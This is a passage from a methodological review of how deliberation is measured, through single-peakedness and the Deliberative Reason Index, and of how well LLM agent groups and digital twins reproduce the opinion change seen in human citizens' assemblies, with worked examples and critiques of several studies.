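List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation brings people closer to a shared line. They used nine Deliberative Polls that asked participants to rank options on 13 issues in total, most of them about electricity in Texas. Their measure is

S = m / n

where n is the number of participants and m is the largest number whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same line. In the cycle above, S is 2/3. That is also the lowest possible value with three options if nobody ranks options as tied. With four options the minimum is 1/3, and with five it is 2/15.

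S rose by an average of 0.101. The increase was 0.141 on the seven issues that had received little public attention and 0.116 on the three that had received a moderate amount. S hardly changed (-0.006) on the three most prominent issues: the Australian head of state, the British monarchy and an airport in New Haven, Connecticut. List and colleagues had expected this, since people have already thought and talked about prominent issues. The largest increase, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue.

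Participants did not generally agree more on which option was best. An index of agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. This is what we would expect if deliberation produces meta-consensus without consensus.

However, some of the increase in S probably comes from people forming a ranking. In the poll for one Texas utility, SWEPCO, 149 of 232 participants had a single first choice among the energy policies beforehand and 224 had one afterwards. Someone without a first choice has no peak, so they shouldn't count as single-peaked on any line. Among the SWEPCO participants who had a first choice, the share whose rankings fit the best line fell from 63 to 58 percent. Repeating this calculation for all 13 issues cuts the average increase by about half, to 0.05. This correction may be too harsh, because people who form a ranking during the event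 could have formed one that fit no shared line. But it suggests that S partly measures the same thing as the fall in undecided participants at Shin-Kori.

People could also move towards a shared line by copying the rankings of politicians they like, without understanding the issue. To check this, List and colleagues split participants into two halves by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. S rose by 0.147 among those who knew more and by 0.052 among those who knew less, which is some evidence of learning, though the two halves may have differed in other ways. Better evidence that the event itself mattered comes from New Haven, where one group discussed the airport first and the other, equal in size, discussed revenue sharing first. In each group, most or all of the increase in S on revenue sharing came in the period when that group discussed it.

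### The Deliberative Reason Index

Single-peakedness depends only on how people rank the options, while the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) also uses their reasons. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) calculates the DRI from a survey in which participants first arrange about 20 to 40 statements by how much they agree with them, then rank a handful of policies. In a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia, one statement was that the road's most important use was tourism. The policies ranged from paving the road to closing it.

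The researchers calculate two correlations for every pair of participants, one for the statements and one for the policies. A correlation of 1 means the two people ranked the items in the same order, and -1 means they ranked them in opposite orders. If people's preferences follow from a shared understanding of the issue, the two correlations should be about equal.

In the main street example, Maya, Lena and a third resident, Tom, rank five considerations by importance: accidents, noise, shops, access and traffic. They also rank four options: closing the street, closing it at weekends, lowering the speed limit and leaving it as it is. The numbers below are their ranks, in the order the items are listed here.

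| | Considerations | Options before discussion | Options after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Tom | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Lena | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

Tom shares most of Maya's priorities, but at first he wants to leave the street as it is, perhaps because his party campaigns for drivers. During the discussion, he realizes that this doesn't fit what he cares about. The rank correlation between two people is

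ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (k³ − k)

where k is the number of items. For Maya and Tom's considerations, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

| Pair | Considerations | Options before | Gap before | Options after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya and Tom | 0.9 | -1 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Maya and Lena | -1 | -1 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Tom and Lena | -0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | -1 | 0.1 |

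The average gap falls from 1.27 to 0.07. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner gives the formula as

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap)

so the group's score rises from -1.53 to 0.87. The amount of disagreement is the same as before, since two people still oppose one. S does not change either, because all the rankings were single-peaked from the start. Only the DRI registers that Tom's choice now fits his reasons.

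### The range of the index

Flechtner gives the range of the DRI as −1 to 1, but the formula allows scores as low as −3, because the gap between two correlations can be as large as 2 and 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. The street group's first score of −1.53 is below the stated minimum. The three voters in the majority cycle also score below it if they agree completely on considerations. Each pair of their rankings has a correlation of −0.5, so every gap is 1.5 and the DRI is −2.

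The mistake is probably in the range, not the formula. Niemeyer and colleagues plot each pair as a point, with agreement on considerations on one axis and agreement on preferences on the other, and measure its perpendicular distance from the diagonal where the two are equal. That distance is the gap divided by √2, so both versions use the same quantity on different scales. They also report that random answers give a DRI close to zero, which fits Flechtner's formula. If people rank four options at random and their considerations are uncorrelated, the average gap is 0.5 and the DRI is 0. Removing the 2 from the formula would produce a range of -1 to 1, but random answers would then score 0.5.

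The score for random answers also depends on the number of options. With uncorrelated considerations, it is about -0.33 for three options and 0.16 for five, so a DRI of 0.2 can be well above chance in one survey and barely above it in another. Niemeyer and colleagues caution that scores are strictly comparable only within the same survey. The software package *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026) calculates the DRI and includes a test that compares a group's score with the scores of randomly rearranged answers. It also has an "original" and an "adjusted" formula, so researchers need to report which one they used.

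### Nineteen human forums

Niemeyer and colleagues analyzed all 19 forums for which they had suitable data, 17 of ordinary citizens and two of stakeholders, all in Western countries. The DRI rose in 16 of the 19. If rises and falls were equally likely, 16 or more rises would happen about once in 450 times. The average rise was 0.113, which they consider substantial because most scores lie between 0 and 1.

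| Group | DRI before | DRI after |
|---|---|---|
| Daintree road | -0.07 | 0.49 |
| Uppsala, briefed on how to deliberate | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala, wrote its own rules and had mental training | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Uppsala, survey only | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Genome editing, Australia | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Genome editing, survey only | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The two groups that only answered the survey twice did not improve noticeably, so repeating the questions is unlikely to explain the rise. But these controls do not separate the effect of discussion from the effect of information. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that information alone can raise the DRI somewhat and that its effect is hard to isolate. As with Deliberative Polls, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from hearing other participants.

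The condition most closely linked to improvement was group building, meaning activities at the start that prepare people to deliberate together. Averaging the published changes by type of activity gives a clear pattern:

| Group building | Forums | Average change in DRI |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any | 1 | -0.13 |
| Formal introductions | 3 | +0.04 |
| A briefing on how to deliberate | 4 | +0.13 |
| Participants work out their own rules | 10 | +0.20 |
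| Own rules and mental training, such as mindfulness | 1 | +0.24 |

The forums also differed in topic, length and participants, so group building may not have caused all of this. In Uppsala, where the groups discussed the same topic, the group with the most preparation improved by only 0.05 more than the group with a briefing. Niemeyer and colleagues also found that group building mattered more on complex issues. Longer forums did not do better. On complex issues, forums with a direct influence on policy tended to score lower, possibly because participants began to act strategically. These last results depend on a model with several interacting conditions and only 16 forums, so I would treat them as tentative.

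### Which statements go into the survey

The DRI can only reflect considerations that the survey includes. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) notes that researchers usually take the survey's statements from a few interviews and a limited selection of media, with no standard procedure and some risk of bias. If Lena's main reason is missing from the list, her preference will look unconnected to her reasons.

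Flechtner's remedy is to have a language model draft statements from a large collection of news articles. This could broaden the range of arguments, though news coverage also has gaps. Niemeyer and colleagues instead defend their approach on the grounds that they compare each group with itself on the same survey, so a poor list should affect the scores before and after discussion in similar ways. This is mostly convincing, unless the discussion raises an important consideration that the list leaves out.

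A complete list can also mislead, because the correlation gives every statement the same weight. Maya and Lena agree about the facts and differ mainly on whether safety or access comes first. If most statements were about those facts, their correlation might be 0.9 on considerations and -1 on policies. The pair would then score -2.8, close to the minimum, even though they understand their disagreement very well. Survey designers can reduce this problem by including statements that set the competing values against each other.

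### Similar members, hostile camps and small groups

If everyone in a group gave identical answers, every gap would be zero and the DRI would be 1, even though the group had no disagreement to understand. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that complete agreement is rare. In their plots, pairs who still disagreed on both considerations and policies also moved closer to the diagonal. They add that participants answered in private and so had nothing to gain by conforming. These points defend their overall result well, but they are less convincing for the Daintree jury, whose record rise in DRI came with growing agreement on what to do about the road.

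Very similar people do not always get a high score. Suppose two people's considerations correlate at 0.95, and they rank four policies identically except that two adjacent policies are swapped. Their correlation on policies is 0.8, so their score is 0.7. But researchers cannot tell from the DRI alone whether people have learned to understand one another or were alike to begin with, which is a particular concern when one language model answers for every member. Researchers also need to report how far apart the answers were before the discussion.

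Opposing camps can also have a high DRI. Maya and Lena's gap is zero in the street example because they have opposite priorities and opposite preferences. It would still be zero if each thought the other's priorities were illegitimate, which would mean they had no normative meta-consensus. The survey records people's own views but not whether they accept other people's reasons. A high DRI is therefore better evidence that people's preferences follow consistently from their reasons than that they respect each other's reasons.

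Many of the groups were also small. Niemeyer and colleagues had complete surveys from only 387 of 722 participants, with between 7 and 52 in each forum. In a group of 12, each person belongs to 11 of the 66 pairs, so one change of mind can noticeably affect the score, as Tom's did. The overall rise across the pooled forums is fairly reliable, but the score of a single small group is much less reliable.

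A group's DRI can rise because people leave. In one forum on climate change, some of the strongest skeptics quit once they realized their views would not prevail, and the DRI of the remaining group rose.

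## Meta-consensus in simulated groups

Discussion raises the DRI of most human groups. Flechtner ran the largest test of whether it does the same for simulated groups, and concludes that language models have a "deliberative deficit", meaning that they discuss politely and give good reasons but don't combine different perspectives into a shared understanding. The results show that the simulated groups behaved differently from the human ones. They are much weaker evidence about what the models can do, because in nearly all the runs the agents had no different perspectives to combine.

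### The DelibSim benchmark

*Can LLMs deliberate?* introduces DelibSim, the simulation software that produced the main results. In each run, five agents discuss a topic from a real citizens' assembly for two rounds, each speaking once per round in random order. Each agent fills in the assembly's own DRI survey before and after the discussion. The twelve topics include climate policy, bioethics and town planning. For comparison, 407 people had answered the same surveys before and after deliberating.

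The agents have no personas. Flechtner compared three conditions:

- In the survey-only condition, the agents answer the survey twice without any discussion.
- The basic prompt tells them that they are in a citizens' assembly and should deliberate.
- The normative prompt also asks them to be respectful, give reasons, consider other perspectives, work towards a shared understanding and avoid premature consensus.

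Nine of the eleven model configurations use a single model for all five agents (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2), and some of these models appear both with and without extended reasoning. The other two configurations mix models from different companies. Each combination was run five times, for a total of 11 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs. A third of these were survey-only, which leaves 1,320 discussions.

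### A gain of 0.03

| | Change in DRI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, normative prompt compared with survey only | 0.029 | -0.004 to 0.076 |
| Agents, basic prompt compared with survey only | smaller | -0.011 to 0.057 |
| People, after compared with before | 0.099 | 0.026 to 0.196 |

The gain under the normative prompt is statistically significant (p = 0.005, or 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons), but its interval includes zero. This is possible because the significance test covers only these twelve topics, while the interval also accounts for the selection of topics. Discussion probably raised the agents' DRI slightly on these topics, but it might not on twelve others.

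The human gain is more than three times as large as the agents', but very uncertain. If we treat the two intervals as independent, people gained 0.07 more than agents, with a 95 percent interval of roughly -0.02 to 0.16. So people probably did gain more, but twelve topics are too few to be sure. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the agents' figure is adjusted for a survey-only condition and the human figure is a plain before-and-after change.

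Discussion raised the agents' DRI most, by about 0.24, on the future of an old timber bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It lowered their DRI on Swiss health care and on how the Swedish city of Uppsala should deal with begging. Flechtner infers that agents do better on concrete local questions and fail on ethically contested ones.

The evidence for this is weak, because no single topic's result remains significant after correction. The bridge is also a strange example of a question with little ethical content, because one of the profiles that Flechtner later built from participants' answers describes replacing it as "cultural erasure". People hardly improved on Swiss health costs either, with their DRI going from 0.26 to 0.27 (Veri 2026, *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*). Uppsala is the better example, since both human groups that deliberated there improved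 substantially.

### Discussions that score like human ones

Flechtner scored the discussions with AQuA, an automated measure related to the Discourse Quality Index and trained on human coding. On its scale from 0 to 4, the agents averaged 2.94 and the participants in Europolis, a European Deliberative Poll, averaged 2.98. The gap is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the agents may be slightly worse, but a difference of 0.04 points hardly matters in practice.

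Flechtner also points out that the agents' scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13 compared with 0.43 for people. This difference may be mostly an artifact, because the agents' figure describes whole sessions while the human figure seems to describe 910 individual contributions. Averaging ten independent contributions with a standard deviation of 0.43 would give session averages with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

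The transcripts show a clearer difference between the agents and people. The agents acknowledged one another's points and built elaborate policy proposals together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to diverge, they were usually developing different parts of the same position.

### Why the agents start so close together

To measure diversity, Flechtner converts each participant's ratings and rankings to a common scale and calculates the distance between each pair of participants. If one person's converted answers to three questions are 1, 0 and -1, and another's are -1, 0 and 1, their answers differ by 2, 0 and 2, and the distance is √(4 + 0 + 4), or about 2.8. A group's diversity is the average distance over all its pairs.

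| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.78 | 17.57 | -1.21 |
| Agents, normative prompt | 6.51 | 6.77 | +0.26 |
| Agents, basic prompt | 6.56 | 6.93 | +0.37 |

The agents started with about a third of the human diversity. Flechtner attributes this to the similar data that companies train their models on, but the design would have produced low diversity anyway. In most configurations, five copies of one model received the same first survey with no persona. Flechtner also set the temperature to zero to remove randomness, so the copies should have given almost identical answers. The remaining differences probably came from small irregularities in how the models run.

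The groups that mixed models are more informative because their agents actually differ. Their starting diversity was about 9.5, half the human level. Mixing models may help more when the agents also have different values. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) simulated policy decisions with small models and found that agents with different value perspectives tended to choose the same option. Giving each perspective its own model reduced the concentration of first choices on a child welfare question from 71 to 46 percent.

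Flechtner calls the change in diversity a reversal, since people moved closer together and agents moved apart. However, agents that begin with almost the same answers can hardly move closer, so noise in the second survey will tend to push their answers apart. When Wan and colleagues gave agents opposing positions, discussion made them more alike, and other simulations with divided agents have mostly produced too much agreement. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend heavily on how far apart the agents start.

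The human result is uncertain too. People's average distance fell by only 6 percent, and they might have moved closer without deliberating, as the control groups did in the two Meta polls that Goyal and colleagues analyzed.

### Personas built from real participants

Flechtner also ran a pilot of 60 discussions in which the agents did have different views. It used two models and three of the topics: the Fremantle bridge, Swiss health costs and Australia's energy future. For each topic, Flechtner sorted the real participants into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. A language model then wrote a profile of each cluster, six to eight sentences long, from the five considerations that most distinguished it. To check the profile, another model read it and guessed which considerations it came from. Flechtner accepted the profile if at least three of the five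 guesses were right, which took about six attempts on average. Each discussion group had one agent from every cluster.

| | Agents with personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity before discussion | 27.7 | 18.8 |
| Change in DRI | -0.058 | +0.099 |
| Change in agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Change in agreement on preferences | -0.008 | +0.104 |

The personas raised diversity from about 7.5 to well above the human level, partly because each cluster got one agent, whatever its size. On energy, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so three of the five agents represented only five of the 29 participants. Building each profile from a cluster's most unusual opinions probably exaggerated the differences further. The pilot therefore tested groups that were more divided than the real ones, and nobody knows how agents with a human level of diversity would have behaved.

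The agents' DRI did not improve. Their agreement on considerations rose almost as much as people's did, but their agreement on preferences did not rise at all. Flechtner instead describes the result as an inversion of the human pattern, with agents changing their considerations to fit their preferences, where people adjust their preferences to fit their considerations. If agents had done this, their DRI should have gone up.

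More likely, agents accepted some of one another's reasons without changing the policies they wanted. This can lower the DRI, as it would for Maya and Lena, the two residents who disagreed about closing the main street. They started with opposite priorities and opposite preferences, so both of their correlations were -1 and their DRI was 1. Suppose each comes to share some of the other's priorities but keeps her ranking of the options. If their correlation on considerations rises to -0.5 while their correlation on preferences stays at -1, the gap grows to 0.5 and their DRI falls to 0. Zhu and colleagues saw similar behavior in simulated foreign policy groups, where advisers rarely changed their core positions even after acknowledging one another's arguments.

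The pilot's prompts probably encouraged this. Flechtner wanted the agents to work out their own preferences, but the instructions for writing the profiles also called for the policies each perspective would support or oppose, and the published examples include them. The profile in favor of nuclear power includes support for public investment in reactors, and the one about the bridge's heritage includes opposition to any widening. Each agent was then prompted to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in both the discussion and the surveys. An agent that followed this instruction would keep its policy ranking but could still change its ratings of the many considerations not covered in its profile.

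The pilot is also too small to rule out a gain like the human one. The published p-value of 0.456 implies a 95 percent interval of roughly -0.21 to +0.10 for the change in DRI, and the upper end is about the same as the human gain of 0.099. That human gain is an average over all twelve assemblies, while one of the pilot's three topics was Swiss health costs, on which people barely improved. The rise in agreement on considerations (p = 0.039) would not remain significant after correction for testing four outcomes. Flechtner calls the pilot diagnostic rather than confirmatory, which seems right.

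### Fifty-four models and 526 people

Flechtner also supports the argument by citing *An Emergent Understanding of Human-AI Collaboration in Deliberation* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2025), which compared individual models with people instead of simulating groups. Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave 54 models the DRI surveys from 24 human deliberations on 19 topics and compared each model's answers with those of the 526 people who had deliberated. A model scores well if it agrees with people on preferences about as much as it agrees with them on considerations.

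The models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34, and people scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. But people consistently outperformed only 23 of the 54 models, while the other 31 did about as well as people on average. Larger, newer and reasoning models were not clearly better. *Triage Against the Machine* (Veri and Niemeyer), a separate comparison on human genome editing, also concludes that AI fails to match human deliberators, although it does well on specific points.

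But the 526 people answered after deliberating, while the models had neither deliberated nor read a transcript. A fairer comparison would be with people who had not yet deliberated. In five Swiss forums for which Veri gives scores, the average rose from 0.35 before deliberation to 0.50 after it. That rise is about as large as the gap between the models and the people, so the lack of deliberation could explain much of the gap. The cases are partly different, though, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

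A model could also connect its reasons and preferences consistently and still score poorly because the people in that case connected them differently. The comparison is therefore a good test of whether a model could stand in for a participant, but it doesn't show whether agents can come to understand one another through discussion.

### Is it a lack of capacity?

Flechtner argues that a system cannot be said to deliberate unless it shows good discussion, a rising DRI and real diversity. That reasoning works only if the experiment gave the system a fair chance to show all three. In the main study, however, the researcher gave every agent the same prompt, which largely determined how diverse the group was.

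Flechtner suggests that training may already give the models the shared understanding that people have to build through discussion. If so, a small gain in DRI mostly means that the agents had little left to build, since agents with identical answers already score 1. Such a group is still a poor simulation of a citizens' assembly, where people have to reconcile real differences, but its small gain does not show that the agents would be unable to reconcile such differences if they had them.

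Other features of the design could have kept the gain small. In the last survey, each agent sees its own earlier ratings and rankings before updating them. In the policy debates that Jang and colleagues ran, a one-line reminder of an agent's position prevented most changes of side. Temperature zero makes the results easier to reproduce, but the five runs of each combination then differ in little more than speaking order. The 1,980 runs therefore provide much less evidence than 1,980 independent runs would.

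The discussions were also very short, with two turns per agent, while citizens' assemblies often last several days. More turns might not help, because longer human forums did not have larger gains in DRI. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), debates between agents running on a small Llama model ended in more agreement after seven rounds than after three. But agents can agree more without better understanding how reasons bear on the options.

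Preparation may matter more than the length of deliberation, since human forums that began with only formal introductions gained hardly more meta-consensus than the agents did. DelibSim's agents did no group building, but a designer could easily add it.

DelibSim has no sealed-monologue control, in which agents can't see one another's messages, so it is unclear whether even the gain of 0.029 depended on reading them. In most of Jang and colleagues' tests, agents reached nearly the same outcome without reading one another's messages.

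Veri is concerned that the standard DRI counts two people as consistent when their answers are unrelated on both considerations and preferences. Both correlations are then near zero, so the gap between them is small. In Veri's simulations, random answers scored 0.39 in groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100. Veri therefore gives pairs less weight when neither correlation exceeds 0.2, and reports that this lowers the two scores to 0.13 and -0.09. The formula as printed would instead raise the scores, because it shrinks the gap. Veri's software presumably reduces the pair's consistency score directly.

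Those figures do not apply directly to DelibSim, because Veri's simulations calculate correlations across respondents, while Flechtner calculates them across survey items for each pair. The problem is probably minor in the main study, where the agents' answers were so alike that few correlations would be near zero. It could matter more with personas that have little in common.

Flechtner limits the conclusion to off-the-shelf models with ordinary prompts, and the models are now about a year old. Within those limits, there is fairly good evidence that agents without personas fail to reproduce the human pattern. But the evidence that agents with different views would also fail comes from 60 discussions in which they were prompted to keep those views.

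### Nobody seems to have tested single-peakedness

Deliberative Polls also suggest that discussion can bring people's rankings closer to fitting a shared arrangement of the options along a line, even when people still prefer different options. No published study appears to have tested whether this happens in simulated groups. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) comes closest. It uses a language model to write policy statements for personas drawn from a pool of 815 adults, then produces each persona's ranking of the statements. However, the personas never discuss the statements, so the study can't show whether discussion changes their rankings.

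DelibSim's agents rank the policy options before and after discussion, so researchers could calculate S, List and colleagues' measure of single-peakedness. They would have to pool agents from many groups, because in a group of five that ranks three options, at most one agent can fail to fit the best line, and the score can only be 0.8 or 1. Even with pooling, the runs without personas would be of little use, because agents that all rank the options the same way already fit a shared line before discussion.

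## Can richer profiles, training or stronger models close the gaps

Researchers built most agents in these tests from only a few facts, such as age, region and party. A defender of simulation can reply that the agents were badly made, and that fuller profiles, training on human behavior or better models would fix them. Changing the prompts did not fix Wali and Tayyab's version of America in One Room. A remedy could give an agent the right opinion before the discussion, or make it respond to arguments as its human counterpart would. There is good evidence that some remedies help with the first, but very little evidence about the second.

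### Two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes and living conditions, took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

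To simulate a person, the researchers put that person's interview, survey answers or both into the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person. The prompt never includes the survey answer the model has to predict. The project began with GPT-4o, but the current results come from Claude Opus 5.5.

| What the agent knows | Same survey answer as the person | Spread of answers (people = 1) | Size of experimental effects (people = 1) |
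|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.70 | 8.2 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.83 | 5.5 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.84 | 5.2 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.87 | 4.9 |
| The person's own earlier answers | 79.5% | | |

The demographic agents were barely more accurate than a rule that always predicts the most common answer, which is right 59.3 percent of the time. The agents with both interview and survey data closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic agents and people's own consistency.

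The fuller profiles also moved agents away from the model's default stance. Agents given demographic profiles agreed with an agent given no information about the person 75 percent of the time, and with the person 61 percent of the time. For agents given interview and survey data, these figures were 64 and 73 percent.

Park and colleagues did not test whether agents change their minds as people do. Their experiments come closest, but each participant saw only one version of each, so the results show differences between groups, not changes within a person. The agents' effects correlated at 0.92 with the human ones, but the typical effect was nearly five times too large. About a third of the excess arose because the agents' answers varied too little, which inflates effects measured relative to the spread of answers.

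An organizer who only needs the public's starting opinions may not need agents. The 2022 General Social Survey matched the participants' overall answers more closely than any of the agents did. About 7 percent of the survey's answers would have to change to match the participants' totals, compared with about 11 percent for the best agents. Three of the researchers, who report this limitation themselves, have since cofounded a company that sells simulations of this kind.

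### Five hundred answers that hardly helped

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found a much smaller benefit from richer profiles. They gave each digital twin one real person's answers to over 500 questions, then compared the twins with those people in 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms and online misinformation. On a scale from 1 to 7, the twins' average error would be about 1.51 points, compared with 1.52 for agents with only demographic information, 1.60 for agents with no information and 2.23 for random answers. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, with an average correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.15 for demographic agents, but they did worse than usual on political questions.

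The content of the profiles probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Peng and colleagues mostly used personality tests, reasoning problems and economic choices. Park and colleagues' survey included many political and social attitudes, from which a model can infer attitudes the survey didn't ask about. The choice of model probably matters less, because fuller profiles helped GPT-4o agents almost as much as Opus 5.5 agents. A designer who needs an agent for a debate on nuclear power should therefore ask the person being simulated about energy, since hundreds of personality questions are a poor substitute.

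More elaborate interviews may not add much either. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reports that interview transcripts improved predictions of how consumers respond to marketing, but that AI-moderated interviews had no clear advantage over static ones.

Software for running discussions between digital twins already exists. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes a mode in which users assemble twins into a focus group, but the paper compares twins with people only on survey answers. Accurate survey answers do not show that the focus groups are realistic, though the software may be useful for trying out questions.

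### Twins that see other people's opinions

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested opinion change. In the original experiment, people rated from 0 to 4 how strongly they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel. They then saw other participants' opinions, could revise their own, and chose whose opinions to follow in later rounds. The researchers made twins of 341 participants and ran them through the same steps with 12 open models, showing each twin what its human counterpart had seen.

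Even with the best model, the twins' first ratings correlated at only 0.31 with those of the people they were modeled on. The twins also changed their ratings more than people did, and each twin's changes hardly matched those of its human counterpart.

To measure conformity, Proma and colleagues calculate the correlation between

(others' average rating − own first rating) and (own second rating − own first rating)

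A high correlation means that the participants who start furthest from the others move the most towards them. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and significantly so for eight.

Regression to the mean could produce part of this correlation even if everyone ignored the others' ratings, because the first rating appears on both sides of it. The prompt may also have encouraged the twins to conform, since it asked for a short rationale "explaining your update", while the people could simply change their rating if they wanted to.

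The twins were also less likely than people to follow others who agreed with them. People followed others whose ratings were, on average, 0.95 points from their own first rating. The average distance was larger for seven of the nine models that could complete this step.

These twins had only demographic details and a short personality test, so the study does not show that rich profiles would fail. Giving agents the right starting opinions probably helps but may not be enough, since the agents in *DEBATE* had the participants' real first ratings and still converged too much.

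### Training on what people write in a group decision

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025) trained models on the behavior of people looking for common ground. Groups of three to five British participants considered a question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model acting as mediator drafted a joint statement. Each person then critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. Participants never saw one another's opinions or critiques.

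The researchers trained models with 1 and 30 billion parameters to write the critique from the question, the person's opinion and the draft. They tested the models on 330 sessions with people and questions that were not in the training data.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that an agent does not have to use the same words as the person to be a good representative. It has to lead the group to an outcome that is worth as much to the participants. They define the error as the largest gap, over a chosen set of mediators and ways of valuing the outcome, between

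expected value with the people's own behavior and expected value with the agents' behavior

The experiment used one mediator and one measure of the outcome, another model's prediction of how much each participant would agree with the final statement. When trained agents wrote all the critiques, predicted agreement was about the same as with the real critiques, but it was clearly lower when untrained agents wrote them.

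The agents can pass this test even if their critiques lead to a statement with different content. Suppose the real critiques lead to a statement in favor of a trial scheme, and the three participants' predicted agreement with it is 5, 6 and 4. If the agents' critiques lead to a statement calling for more research, and predicted agreement is again 5, 6 and 4, the agents pass. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual critiques, so replacing one person's critique with a bad one often made little difference.

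A published example shows how a critique can be too bland. A participant discussing a wealth tax worried that rich people would leave the country. The smaller trained model just agreed with the draft and wrote that it "captures the nuances of the issue well". The larger one raised the participant's worry.

The experiment is good evidence that training can help an agent raise the objections its counterpart would. But the agents did not write the initial opinions or talk to one another, no people judged the new statements, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

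Training also improves predictions of survey answers. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' interviews and surveys, which raised its accuracy from 69.0 to 75.2 percent. The trained model reached 62.2 percent when given only demographic information, so training did not replace a good profile. The training data also included other participants' answers to the questions the model had to predict. Such answers would not be available before a deliberation on a new topic.

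Training may help less when the questions are new. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a specially trained model that can run on a laptop with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which received a few examples in the prompt. On opinion surveys of a kind seen in training, all three misplaced around 6 percent of answers. On new questions, the trained model misplaced 4.7 percent and the two Claude models 3.7 and 3.3 percent. The evidence is mixed, however, because training did reduce errors on unseen topics in *DEBATE*.

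### Profiles of a viewpoint

An agent could also represent a way of reasoning instead of a person. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* builds on discursive representation, the idea that a deliberation should include the important arguments and values in a society, whoever voices them. Veri models agents on profiles of reasoning from real citizens' assemblies and tests whether they reproduce each profile's typical arguments. Such an agent could present a perspective that nobody in a small group holds.

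The abstract describes this test but gives no results. In Flechtner's pilot, which also built agents from clusters of real participants, discussion did not raise the DRI. A discursive agent is also harder to check than a digital twin, because it has no single human counterpart. Researchers could compare its change of opinion with the average change among the people in its cluster, if the profile uses only data from before the deliberation.

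Another option is to give agents explicit values. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, told models to imagine being a person who greatly values one thing, such as power or tradition. The relationships between values across the models' answers resembled those in human studies, with similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.88 out of 1.

However, up to 53 percent of people have no single dominant value. On average, the model simulated them best when it was given no value instruction. That works for a questionnaire, but in a simulated discussion it could give about half the group the model's default stance, and the other agents may already drift towards that stance.

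### Larger and newer models

Many of the models in these studies are old, so the gaps might close as models improve. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested for this trend in 85 models that differed mainly in size and training compute, and in 35 others with up to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at predicting most survey answers and choices in psychology experiments. But accuracy improved much less when the models had to use Americans' earlier answers to a survey begun in 1986 to predict the same people's answers in 2019. This task is the most like predicting a deliberation because it requires knowing how an individual will change, although these changes took years and had many causes.

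Other comparisons are mixed. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models predict groups' answers to questions in 20 datasets, also finds that larger models do better, but the best one scored only 40.8 out of 100. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that smaller models often did better than larger ones. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got the best overall results from the older GPT-4.1.

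A stronger model can also do worse on some measures that matter in a group. In Park and colleagues, agents running on Opus 5.5 matched people's survey answers 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more often than those running on GPT-4o. But among agents built from interviews, the spread of answers fell from 93% to 84% of the human spread, and the factor by which the agents overstated experimental effects rose from 3.3 to 5.2. The prompts for the two models also differed, so the change of model may not explain all of these differences.

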